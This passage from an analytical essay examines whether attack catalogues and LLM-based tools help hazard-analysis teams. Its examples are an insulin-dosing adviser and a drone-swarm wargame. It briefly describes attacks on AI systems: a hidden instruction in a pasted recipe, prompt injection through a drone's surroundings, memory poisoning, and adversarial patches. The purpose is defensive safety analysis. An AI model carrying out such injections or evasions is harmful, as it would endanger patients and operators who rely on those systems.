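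Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the scenarios. A scenario counted as correct only if both models accepted every step, which is a strict rule. But they checked only whether the steps were consistent with the device description and the vulnerability record, and relevant to false data injection. The evaluation didn't test any attacks on a device.

People did assess five scenarios, one per device, when choosing among three language models, and they rated 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps correct. But these scenarios were mostly different from those in the main test. Their vulnerabilities have identifiers from 2019 to 2024 (one scenario has no identifier), while 35 of the 36 vulnerabilities in the main test date from 2025. One of the five also pairs Linux with CVE-2019-0708 (BlueKeep), a Windows flaw.

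MedAIScout matched the d-Nav device with model inversion, which reveals private data and doesn't in itself cause a wrong dose. SAMD's prompt is nevertheless about how the attacker could mislead the model, and the judges accepted all four d-Nav scenarios. They may have checked whether each scenario was coherent but not whether the listed attack could do what the scenario required.

SAMD saves a lot of time however one counts it. It took about three minutes for the eye-disease device, although the times per item that Hallajiyan and colleagues report for the tool add up to about nine. They estimate that the work would take 5.5 hours by hand, allowing two minutes to judge each of 54 vulnerabilities and ten minutes to write up each of the 22 that SAMD selected. The comparison leaves out the human review that they recommend. Checking the 22 selected vulnerabilities at two minutes each would add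 44 minutes, not counting the time to read the scenarios.

### What SAMD can't find

All these accuracy figures cover only the scenarios the tool produced, so they don't show what share of the possible scenarios it found. A tool that wrote one correct scenario and missed a hundred would score 100%, and the embryo device's perfect score is based on a single scenario.

By design, SAMD also excludes some scenarios. It covers only false data that reaches the model during use, so it leaves out poisoning of the training data. Its filter also rejects flaws that only disclose information or only stop a service. For the insulin adviser, this would rule out the second loss, disclosure of health data. It would also rule out an attack that stopped glucose readings from reaching the app, although a missing reading can be as dangerous as a false one.

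SAMD might well find that someone could alter the glucose readings through a flaw in the phone's Bluetooth software. It would probably miss the recipe with a hidden instruction, even though that attack feeds false data to the dose model during use. The patient pastes the recipe into the meal note, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw that CVE would record.

Older security lists also describe attacks on machine learning only coarsely. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) catalogues attacks on language models that look up documents before they answer. It matches the attacks to CWE, a public list of software weakness types, and 14 of the 16 poisoning attacks fit only one category.

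GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so the same pipeline would probably make fewer errors with a newer model. But a newer model wouldn't recover the excluded attacks, because it would still be instructed to reject them.

### Starting from the system description

Other tools give the language model no attacks. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They started with a description of the app and asked for everyone it might affect, including people who never use it. This produced 20 stakeholders, then 145 losses, then 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

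Some of the results surprised the researchers, such as the hazard that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas. No catalogue of attacks would suggest this hazard, because it needs no attacker. But none of the four hazards they published as examples involves an attack, even though the app takes its trail information from an outside service whose text could carry an injected instruction.

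Software can generate many hazards in minutes, but the more it generates, the more people have to sort through to decide which ones matter. Hong and colleagues designed controls for three of the 50 hazards and examined one control action in detail. They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that people without safety training may do a more superficial analysis.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o more of STPA's structure. Each prompt contained the losses and hazards, a few examples, and a picture of the control structure. They tested this on the aircraft brake system from the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

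The second score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers included hazards that the Handbook takes from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. The raters accepted "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection" as correct and useful in an analysis of aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these scenarios by pointing out, correctly, that a scenario may link to a hazard without an unsafe control action, but a satellite is not part of the control structure that the model was supposed to analyse. Several of the other printed scenarios name one failed component and its result, which Leveson and Thomas warn against.

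A smaller test in the same study did measure misses. The model had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses, across 75 pairs from five of the Handbook's examples. It found every link that the Handbook lists and proposed some others. At least one of these looks like a real omission from the Handbook, which doesn't connect the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a non-patient. Checking links is a modest, repetitive job, but a model is useful as a second check.

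A tool can also consult the catalogue after it generates scenarios. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes software that generates attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, and then matches the steps to a standard catalogue of techniques. The catalogue supplies common names without limiting what the model can propose. A HAZOP team does something similar when it reads the catalogue only after finding its own causes.

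### Software that extends the catalogue

Language models can also search for attacks that the catalogues lack. Foundjem and colleagues built a system of five software agents to search the research literature, extract attacks, and compare them with ATLAS. Starting from 14 well-known papers, the system found 4,820 articles and read a random sample of 300. It reported threats missing from ATLAS, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and a method that improves an attack on a model by using the model's own comparisons between candidate inputs. The comparison used a version of ATLAS with 52 techniques, about half the current number, so MITRE may have added some of these threats since.

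Random sampling works well for estimating how common known attacks are, but it is likely to miss rare ones. An attack described in only one of the 4,820 articles had about a 6% chance of being in the sample. The search also returned only articles containing at least one term from a list that included "data poisoning", "model inversion" and "backdoor attack", so it would have missed any paper that described a new kind of attack without using one of the listed terms.

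The labels for lifecycle stage may be more useful to a HAZOP team than the extra threats. Foundjem and colleagues labelled each vulnerability with the earliest stage of a model's life at which an attacker could use it. Two security professionals checked these labels, along with labels for the affected software and infrastructure, and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). If people can place entries that consistently, an organiser could sort a catalogue by node before the session.

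*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on more papers, 932, and its taxonomy has 507 entries at the lowest level. That is far too many to read aloud in a meeting, though software could work through them. None of the six language-model benchmarks it examines covers any of the 27 entries on disrupting a service, so a catalogue built from benchmark results would omit them too.

### Does a language model need the list?

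A language model has already been trained on much of what the catalogues contain, so giving it the list again may add little. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of this. It describes a tool that reconstructs attacks on vehicles using a knowledge base made from 12,786 vulnerability records and 140 reports of security events. Pi, Lee and colleagues tested the tool on four published attacks, removing each attack's own records from the knowledge base and the vehicle's name from the query. Removing the entire knowledge base changed scores by less than 1.2 points out of 100.

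The model does as well without a knowledge base, which is hard to reconcile with Pi and colleagues' argument that the quality of the knowledge base is the main influence on performance. A simpler explanation is that attacks described in general terms are easier to reconstruct, whatever the source of the knowledge. The one clear advantage of the knowledge base was that an analyst could trace a proposed step back to a record.

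The result has limits. The four attacks are well documented, so a model may recognise one even without the vehicle's name. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which judged the answers, was also one of the eight models tested and came first. The models were good at suggesting how an attack might begin and how it might ultimately affect the vehicle, but much worse at the intermediate steps that depend on a particular manufacturer's software. An engineer who knows the product would have to supply those steps, with or without a list.

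*SMSI* (2026) reports a similar result for a narrower task, in which a language model matched known vulnerabilities to ATT&CK techniques. Hints from two other security catalogues didn't help. With them, the model's first five suggestions included the correct techniques slightly less often.

Neither study shows whether a list helps a model find more of a system's problems. To measure that, researchers need to know which problems the system has. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods, one of which draws on ATLAS, to a company's system for turning customers' e-mails into market reports. They found that the methods offered limited support for supply-chain risks and for problems involving people. But they judged the methods against OWASP's top ten, so finding a threat outside that list did not count.

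In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used a better test. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on two applications whose developers had deliberately included known flaws. ThreMoLIA gives GPT-5 several threat lists, including ATLAS and OWASP's, while Microsoft's tool applies STRIDE to a diagram. In a mock banking application with 63 flaws, ThreMoLIA found 46 from the diagram and its description alone, and 58 after the team added project documents and merged two sets of results. Microsoft's tool found 35. ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool found none of them.

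A list without machine learning attacks is an obvious explanation for those ten misses, but the two tools also use different models. GPT-5 might have found the same flaws without the lists, and Adamov and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't count false alarms, so a tool could improve its score by proposing more threats.

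## Do lists help analysts find more, or make them overlook what is not listed?

A short search in December 2026 found no published experiment comparing what HAZOP or STPA teams found when given a catalogue of attacks on machine learning with what other teams found without one, though such an experiment may exist. For STPA, the nearest result is Pereira and colleagues' preliminary evaluation of their tool that suggests attacks. Tuma (2024) proposed a controlled experiment on whether practitioners judge threats better when they have supporting material, such as advice from a language model. That experiment would start with threats already identified, so it wouldn't show whether the material helps people find new ones.

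Two older bodies of research are more informative, although neither involved machine learning. Experiments in air traffic management suggest that a catalogue of threats can improve an analyst's results, but psychology experiments suggest that people barely notice what is missing from a list.

### Security catalogues in air traffic management

*Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) describes research that began with focus groups, in which 20 experts in air traffic management discussed what makes a security assessment succeed. Catalogues were not their main concern. The researchers attached 248 labels to the discussions, of which five were for catalogues of threats and safeguards and 16 were for "clear steps in the process". From these discussions, the researchers theorized that beginners use a catalogue to find threats, whereas experts use one to check that they have forgotten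 nothing.

They tested the theory in 2014 on a remotely operated control tower. Controllers who use such a tower work away from the airport and watch the runway through cameras and other sensors. Over two days, participants identified threats to this system and proposed safeguards. Some had a short catalogue written for air traffic management, and others had a long one for computer systems of any kind.

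| | Specialised catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Safeguards | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |

Security experts from industry then rated each participant's threats from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the threats weren't specific to the control tower, and a 4 meant they were. Labunets measured quality instead of counting threats because anyone with a catalogue could copy out dozens of irrelevant ones. This was sensible, but the ratings don't show which relevant threats a participant missed, or whether a participant found any that weren't in the catalogue.

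In one experiment, 18 master's students worked in nine pairs, five with a specialised catalogue and four with a general one. The pairs with the specialised catalogue averaged 3.33 for their threats, and the others averaged 3.08. A difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The students nonetheless considered the specialised catalogue more useful. Since no pair worked without a catalogue, the experiment can't show whether either one helped.

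In the experiment with professionals, fifteen people from Italian air traffic companies worked alone, five with each catalogue and five with neither. The following averages are calculated from every participant's scores, which Labunets published.

| Group | Threats listed, on average | Quality of the threats, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised catalogue | 18.6 | 3.6 |
| General catalogue | 14.2 | 2.7 |
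| No catalogue | 14.0 | 2.8 |

People with the general catalogue did about as well as people without a catalogue. Those with the specialised catalogue did better, but with five people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance (an exact rank test comparing their quality scores with those of the no-catalogue group gives p = 0.24).

Labunets reports a stronger result for security experts. The four with a catalogue averaged 4.1 on a five-point scale for their threats, compared with 2.8 for the five without one (p = 0.02). For safeguards, the averages were 3.75 and 2.8 (p = 0.03). These large differences are the best experimental evidence that a catalogue can help someone who already knows the subject.

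The result comes from only nine people, who were not randomly assigned to their groups. The organisers assigned only people they counted as security experts to work without a catalogue. Those five had 5 to 18 years of work experience, while the four with a catalogue had 2 to 7. If experience helps, this should have favoured the group without a catalogue, which makes the result more impressive. But people with long careers may also have put less effort into a training exercise.

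The four catalogue users counted as experts may not all have been experts. Only one combination of four catalogue users produces the averages that Labunets reports, and the table of participants lists two of those four as having no security knowledge. The table also lists one catalogue user as knowledgeable whom the analysis counted as a non-expert, and one of the five "experts" without a catalogue as having no security knowledge. If the table is right, the comparison is between three experts with a catalogue, who averaged 4.0, and four without one, who averaged 2.9. The catalogue users still have the higher average, but p rises to 0.14.

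Safety engineers would most like to know whether a catalogue can stand in for a missing security expert. de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, conclude that non-experts with a catalogue found threats of the same quality as experts without one. This is the experiment that Labunets describes, not a second one, and the figures don't support so firm a conclusion. The non-experts averaged 2.5 and the experts 2.8. A test for a difference found none (p = 0.50), but a test designed to show that two groups are equivalent failed as well (p = 0.15). With groups this small, the two could be equally good or some way apart. (*Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) likewise reports the student experiment that appears in the thesis.)

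### What the participants noticed

Participants with the general catalogue complained that it was hard to navigate. One professional who had no catalogue reported seeing neighbours get lost in its pages and keep returning to "the same two or three items". This is one onlooker's remark, and the finished lists don't quite support it, since the five people with the general catalogue listed 9, 9, 9, 17 and 27 threats. Still, nine is a short list to take from a catalogue of 621, and one person with no catalogue listed 24.

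Catalogue users gave the method higher scores for helping them brainstorm about threats. On a five-point scale, they averaged 4.2 with the specialised catalogue and 4.0 with the general one, against 3.2 for people with neither. They were also more confused about how to apply the method. Despite their high scores for brainstorming, users of the general catalogue produced threats of slightly lower quality than people with no catalogue did. A HAZOP team's own opinion of an attack list is therefore a poor guide to whether the list is working.

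Several participants liked the specialised catalogue because each threat came with matching safeguards. One said that once you had the threat, finding the safeguard was "a mechanical work". Choosing safeguards this way saves time, but it would worry a safety engineer, because a safeguard that suits the threat in general may not suit the system. HILLS has this weakness in the row that pairs attacks on a model's inputs with defensive distillation.

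One assessor rated the best list excellent because it was the only one with a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. The professional who wrote it had the specialised catalogue. By this assessor's account, the other 14 professionals, nine of whom also had a catalogue, analysed an air traffic control tower without mentioning that aircraft might come too close together. An STPA analyst would have recorded this as a hazard in the first step, before looking at any threats.

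### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. In 1978 three psychologists published an experiment on whether people notice when branches are missing (details in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). The full tree, for a car that wouldn't start, had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each branch.

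Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches removed. A student who noticed the omission should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems", 19.5% under the starting system, 14.4% under ignition and 5.1% under mischief. When the last three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have risen to 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%.

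That figure is close to what one would expect if the students had forgotten the ignition system and scaled the branches they could see up to 100%. In the full tree, the battery, fuel, engine and "other" branches together accounted for 61.1% of failures, so "other" would have become 7.8 ÷ 61.1 = 12.8%. The same calculation gives 43.2% for the battery, which matches the students' answer. The table compares each group's answer with both extremes.

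| Group | Branches removed | If they forgot the missing branches | What they gave "other" | If they allowed for them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 13% | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 17% | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 10% | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on these figures the mechanics made about a third of the necessary adjustment, whereas the students who saw the same tree made about 4% of it. The groups are small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though even the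 more knowledgeable people did not adjust fully.

In a second experiment, people who saw a tree with branches missing gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, from all causes combined, than people who saw the full tree. If the same thing happens in a hazard analysis, a team with an incomplete list of attacks will underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge where it comes from.

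Dubé-Rioux and Russo repeated the test with professional managers in 1988 and found the same bias. They reduced it by having the managers think of further causes before making their estimates. A HAZOP team could similarly stop after reading the attack list and try to add to it. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that, among people with little knowledge of the subject, those who had to generate many causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who generated only a few. This was apparently because they found the longer task difficult and concluded that there couldn't be many other causes. People with more knowledge relied on the causes they had actually thought of.

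A leader who asks a diabetes nurse for ten attacks that aren't on the list might therefore convince the nurse that the list is nearly complete, so asking for two might be safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the bias. People might not think of the missing causes, they might think of them but put them under a remaining branch because the categories are ambiguous, or they might assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied a cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and separately observed which causes people thought of and where they put them. The main reason for the bias was that people didn't think of the missing causes. Ambiguity also contributed when the categories were unclear, but trust in the tree contributed nothing.

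The result for trust may not hold for attack catalogues, because MITRE and NIST have much more authority than a tree in a psychology experiment. A pump engineer has good reason to assume that the specialists at those organisations know more about attacks than the team does.

These catalogues could easily be ambiguous. Suppose a supplier accidentally sends the makers of the insulin adviser a mislabelled batch of glucose records. A team using OWASP's list might file this under "supply chain risks" or "data and model poisoning", consider it covered, and then choose safeguards against attackers rather than mistakes.

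### Three ways a list could narrow the search

A team might overlook unlisted causes for several reasons, and the remedies differ. With the insulin adviser, for example, a relative who knows the patient's passcode could open the app, enter a large meal that the patient never ate, and confirm the dose. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning is unlikely to suggest this cause, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

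**Unlisted causes may not come to mind.** While the team reads about altered readings and hidden instructions, nobody thinks of the relative. Russo and Kolzow's result supports this most directly, because they observed which causes people thought of as well as the estimates people gave.

Research on memory has found a similar effect, known as part-list cuing. Slamecka showed in 1968 that people who study a list of words and then see some of them as a reminder recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no reminder. One explanation is that the words shown keep coming to mind and interfere with recall of the others. In a hazard session, an engineer who already knows about shared passcodes could fail to think of them for the same reason.

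Design fixation affects people who are inventing ideas rather than remembering them. In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave engineering designers an example solution, and the designers tended to copy its features, including some they had been told to avoid. Writing a loss scenario also involves invention, so a team that has just read a vivid ATLAS case study may write several variations on it.

**The team may stop when it reaches the end of the list.** The last entry feels like a natural place to finish, even though somebody might well have thought of the unlisted relative after another ten minutes. None of these experiments tests this. Participants in the fault tree experiments filled in a fixed form, so they did not have to decide when to stop. The professionals in the control tower experiment had two days with or without a catalogue. The closest evidence is Goromaru's observation that some HAZOP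 teams write one thing in each box and stop thinking, but this comes from practice and was not measured.

**Teams may give listed causes too much weight.** The team does think of the relative and records the cause, but then spends most of its time and safeguards on prompt injection. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 2012, reprinted from 1978) report that people considered a branch more important when it was split into two, although its content was the same. Catalogue compilers also divide some attacks much more finely than others. A team that sees prompt injection broken into dozens of techniques, next to a single line for "someone else uses the phone", may conclude that most of the danger comes from prompt injection.

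Studies of how people judge causes of death suggest another source of unequal weight. Slovic and colleagues found that people's estimates of how many Americans died from each cause had a correlation of about 0.7 with newspaper coverage. Both newspapers they examined carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. They point out that the influence could run either way, since newspapers also write about what their readers already consider important.

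Attack catalogues have a similar slant, because their compilers collect what researchers publish and companies report. The catalogues will include an attack that makes a good conference paper, but probably not misuse by a relative who has the user's passcode. Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. A HAZOP team that spends half an hour on model inversion may become more worried about it just from having discussed it.

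The fault tree estimates don't fully distinguish forgetting unlisted problems from overweighting listed ones. The estimates had to add up to 100, so any share participants didn't give to "all other problems" went to the branches they could see. A HAZOP team, however, can add a row to its worksheet without taking anything away from the others. The extra weight on listed items would appear later, when the team decides which rows need action.

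### How far this applies to a hazard session

The lack of a group without a list limits the fault tree experiments more than the difference between cars and software does. The researchers only compared a short list with a longer one, and people with no tree might have overlooked the ignition system even more often. The results therefore show that an incomplete list is worse than a complete one, but not that it is worse than none. The memory experiments did compare people who had reminders with people who had none, so they are better evidence that a list can do harm.

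The tasks in these studies also differ from hazard analysis. HAZOP teams mostly think of causes rather than estimate what share of failures each cause accounts for, a difference that Russo and Kolzow's work partly addresses. In part-list cuing experiments, people do produce items, but they recall them from a list of words they have just studied, and no analyst has studied a complete list of the ways an insulin adviser can fail. Design fixation is the closest match for writing scenarios, though designers usually need only one good solution, while a hazard team wants to find as many different problems as it can.

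Most participants in these experiments worked alone, and groups seem to be somewhat less biased. *Information Technology Support For Debiasing Group Judgments* (Benbasat and Lim, 2000) describes two earlier comparisons. In one, people judged whether the letter R appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. It is more often third, but words that begin with R are easier to recall. The bias affected 54% of individuals and 33% of four-person groups. In the other, groups estimated the frequency of causes of death with 23.7% less bias than individuals.

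Benbasat and Lim then tested ways to reduce the bias further, using 40 teams of three business students. The teams rated how important various activities were to a secretary's job, a task in which people tend to overrate the activities that come easily to mind. Some teams talked and others typed messages, and some also had software for collecting ideas. Both the messages and the software reduced the bias, because the teams paid more attention to less obvious activities. In conversation, people forget or suppress ideas while waiting for someone else to finish. HAZOP sessions are conversations, so having several people in the room may not give the full benefit of their different knowledge.

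However, a HAZOP team is more varied than three business students. A sensor engineer and a diabetes nurse know different things, so the same attack list is unlikely to block the same ideas in both. A nurse who has seen relatives manage patients' insulin may think of the shared passcode even after the leader reads out many entries about prompt injection. A good HAZOP team might therefore narrow its ideas less than the groups in the experiments did, but nobody has measured this.

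Professional teams do overlook causes of failure. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems, and the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a single fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. They do not suggest that a list was to blame in either case. The examples show that experienced engineers can miss causes on their own, and a good list might have helped them miss fewer.

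Guidewords may narrow attention less than attack names do, because they leave the cause open. A fault tree branch such as "ignition system defective" falls somewhere between the two, because it names a part of the car but not what went wrong with it. It is more like a HAZOP node than a guideword. The experiment therefore applies most directly to a team that has left out a whole node, such as the monthly retraining of the dose model. Nothing in the completed worksheet for the other eight nodes would alert the team to the omission.

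An "other" row in the worksheet is unlikely to stop analysts from overlooking what is not listed. The fault tree had an "other" category, and the instructions explained why it was there, but people still overlooked what was missing.

The two lines of research have conflicting implications for how long a catalogue should be. In the control tower experiment, people preferred the specialised catalogue and may have done better with it, which suggests that an organiser should cut ATLAS down to the techniques that matter for the system. The fault tree experiment suggests that the team won't notice what the organiser leaves out. If the organiser of a session on the insulin adviser keeps 15 of the 101 techniques, nobody is likely to think of the other 86. The choice of entries then matters more than how the team uses them, and someone who understands both the attacks and the product needs to make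 it.

### Reading the catalogue last

The security experts in the control tower experiment would reduce the risk of narrowing by starting from their own experience and turning to the catalogue afterwards, in one participant's words, "to cover generic aspects that could be forgotten". In a HAZOP, the team would first do a guideword pass without the list of attacks, then a catalogue pass, using the list to look for anything it had missed.

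None of the experiments tested whether the guideword pass should come before the catalogue pass, but that order fits what is known about memory. A list can't make people overlook a cause they have already written down. If the nurse has recorded the relative with the passcode in the guideword pass, that cause stays in the analysis even when everyone then starts thinking about prompt injection. The order should also make it easier to see what the catalogue contributed, because any cause that appears only in the catalogue pass probably came from the list.

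Having a team list its own ideas before reading the catalogue would do less to keep it from giving the catalogue's attacks too much weight. A team that ranks its rows straight after reading the catalogue will have those attacks fresh in mind and its own ideas from the morning half forgotten. The team could also still stop at the last entry, unless the leader then asks for further causes.

The advice also comes from people who already had security experience. Participants without it described the catalogue as "a good starting point". Engineers who have never heard of model inversion won't think of it in the guideword pass, however long the leader waits, and trying to imagine attacks for an hour may only discourage them. But they lose little by getting those attacks from the list later, and in the meantime they can work on the deviations they do understand. For the insulin adviser, those include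 sensors that drift, patients who confirm doses out of habit, and relatives who know the passcode.

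## What did a wargame find when both sides started from losses?

Reading the catalogue last makes sense only if a team can find a good deal without it. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame that gives some idea of how much a team can find. The three work at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In the wargame, one team (Blue) chose defences for a system and another (Red) planned attacks on it. Both started from losses and used a version of STPA-Sec.

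The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base, all supervised by one operator. The operator told a language model agent what the drones should do. The agent turned the request into mission commands, which passed through a tool server to each drone's flight control system. A vision model processed the sensor data and reported its detections, and the operator received alerts.

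### Two versions of the same method

Blue knew the design and followed the usual steps from losses to attack scenarios. It prioritised defences that would work in several scenarios.

Red had incomplete knowledge of the system, as a real attacker would, so it couldn't copy Blue's control structure. It used a design method by Poh to work out what any drone with this job must do, and arrived at five responsibilities: decide on a mission plan, turn the plan into actions, avoid obstacles and aircraft, stay stable and on route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. All five existed in Blue's design. Red then prioritised attacks that would work regardless of the drone's design, and noted what it would need to find out first.

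The teams named the same four losses but numbered them differently.

| Loss | Blue's number | Red's number |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of equipment or property | 2 | 4 |
| Failure to defend the base | 3 | 2 |
| Loss of sensitive information | 4 | 1 |

Their hazards also largely matched. Blue listed seven and Red six, partly because Blue separated false alarms from missed intruders while Red had a single hazard for inaccurate reports. Walsh and colleagues expected this, since hazards don't depend on how designers implement a system.

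However, Blue missed one hazard, a drone that nobody can control. This is surprising, because a runaway drone is dangerous whether or not anyone has attacked it. The omission also gave Blue less reason in the later steps to look for ways to lose control of a drone. Several of Red's attacks, such as jamming the radio, could have that effect. Walsh and colleagues don't say how many of Red's surprises were due to the missing hazard.

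### Three attacks on the alert

Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks that lead to the same unsafe control action, in which the drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.

In the first, the intruders disguised themselves as the base's own forces, because a drone guarding a base must not raise the alarm at friendly troops. Blue had planned to identify its troops with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can recognise, so the attack failed, assuming the intruders couldn't obtain a marker.

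The second attack uses an adversarial patch, a pattern that makes a vision model err. The model may fail to detect intruders who wear one. Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken the patterns' effect. Nobody could say whether either defence would work, so the recorded outcome was that someone would have to test them.

The third attack was a decoy. The drone automatically leaves its planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so Red proposed creating something ambiguous away from the real intruders. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

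Nothing malfunctions in the decoy attack. The vision model is right to treat the signal as ambiguous, and the drone follows its rule, much as every part of the Mars Polar Lander met its specification. A wandering animal could draw the drone away by accident. A HAZOP team could find the problem by applying "other than" to the drone's position, without thinking of an attacker. A second drone could cover the gap, but another of Red's attacks triggers investigations by two drones at once.

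### What the score measures

Red proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%), and 10 (48%) at least partly succeeded. Walsh and colleagues ask their audience whether Red or Blue won, but these figures don't determine a winner.

The count of unanticipated attacks is useful because most of the studies of software tools could not measure what the tools missed. Here a second team, Red, supplied attacks to check Blue's analysis against. But Red's list was not complete either, and Walsh and colleagues don't report how many attacks Blue foresaw but Red did not propose.

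The totals also don't show whether the unanticipated attacks were the ones that succeeded. A team can foresee an attack but have no good defence against it, and a general defence can stop an attack that nobody foresaw, as Young and Leveson argued. Since 11 attacks failed and Blue had anticipated only ten, at least one that Blue hadn't anticipated failed, though that could be the attack that wasn't relevant.

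Whether an attack succeeded was mostly a matter of judgement. Walsh and colleagues compare Red's scenarios with Blue's planned defences and don't describe any tests on a working drone. All 21 attacks still received a verdict of successful, partly successful or not successful, including the patch attack that needed testing. A few practical tests could easily change the total of ten.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and gives attackers a more holistic view of a system. The first conclusion has some support, since Blue anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, although nobody knows how many it would have anticipated with another method. The second is plausible given the variety of Red's attacks, but no red team worked without STPA-Sec, so the variety may have come from what Red's members already knew about drones. The exercise also covered only one system.

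### How many of the attacks are in the catalogues?

Walsh and colleagues name 20 of the 21 attacks. The sorting below is ours, and it is based on the attacks' short titles, except for the three worked examples.

An attack is a clear match if a catalogue of attacks on machine learning has an entry describing it and the attack depends on the system having a trained model. The match is doubtful if the attack meets only one of these conditions, even loosely, or if its title is too short to tell. An attack that meets neither condition counts as outside the catalogues.

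| Result | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clear match | Prompt injection through the drone's surroundings; poisoning the language model's memory with false detections; images that cause false alerts; adversarial patches | 4 |
| Doubtful | Disguise; a decoy for one drone; decoys for two drones at once; too many alerts for the operator; defeating a system that classifies by majority; flooding the computers or network | 6 |
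| Outside: physics | Very thin wires; mirrors that mislead the lidar; attacking when the sensors work badly; draining the battery; collisions in bad weather | 5 |
| Outside: communications and navigation | Blocking GPS; making GPS drift; leaving a drone unable to navigate; jamming the radio | 4 |
| Outside: fail-safes | Setting off fail-safes by making sensors fail | 1 |

The operator's overload is the hardest case. It closely matches ATLAS technique AML.T0046, MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, in which an attacker causes so many detections that analysts waste time reviewing them, or makes an agent repeatedly request human approval. But a simple motion detector could overwhelm an operator just as well. The two decoy attacks resemble the same technique, except that they waste a drone's time instead of an analyst's.

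Disguise fits the definition of evasion, since the intruders alter what the model sees, but a uniform can also fool a human guard. Flooding resembles the ATLAS technique "Denial of AI Service", although it works against any networked computer. The attack on majority classification is probably a form of evasion, but how it works isn't clear from its title. The mirrors, in the "outside" rows, would count as evasion if a trained model interpreted the lidar data, but Walsh and colleagues don't say whether one did.

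Between four and ten of the 20 named attacks therefore match a catalogue entry, and about half are outside the catalogues. The comparison used only the main classes and techniques, so searching every sub-technique might find another match or two.

A team that took all its prompts from a machine learning catalogue would have had none for the attacks in the "outside" rows, and the fault tree experiments suggest it might not have noticed the gap. But no team in the wargame worked from a catalogue alone, and someone who knows drones could have thought of radio jamming even while using one.

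The insulin adviser has similar weaknesses. Someone could block the radio link between the sensor and the phone, or trigger so many alarms that the patient silences the app. Neither attack requires the dose model to make a mistake. STPA's question about missing feedback leads directly to the blocked link, whereas a list that begins with evasion and poisoning doesn't.

Starting from losses left gaps too. None of the 20 titles mentions corrupting the vision model's training data, although Walsh and colleagues list this as a new way to attack AI systems. Red's five responsibilities all describe what a drone does in operation, and Blue's diagram shows no training loop, so neither team's starting material suggested this attack. Most STPA studies of machine learning have the same gap.

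Nor does any title mention stealing information, the loss that Red numbered first, though a captured drone or a prompt injection might lead to it. ATLAS has techniques for both poisoning training data and extracting information. If Red had read the catalogue after finishing its own list, it would have had good reason to add both. (The unnamed attack may have been one of them.)

### Testing the model and neglecting the system

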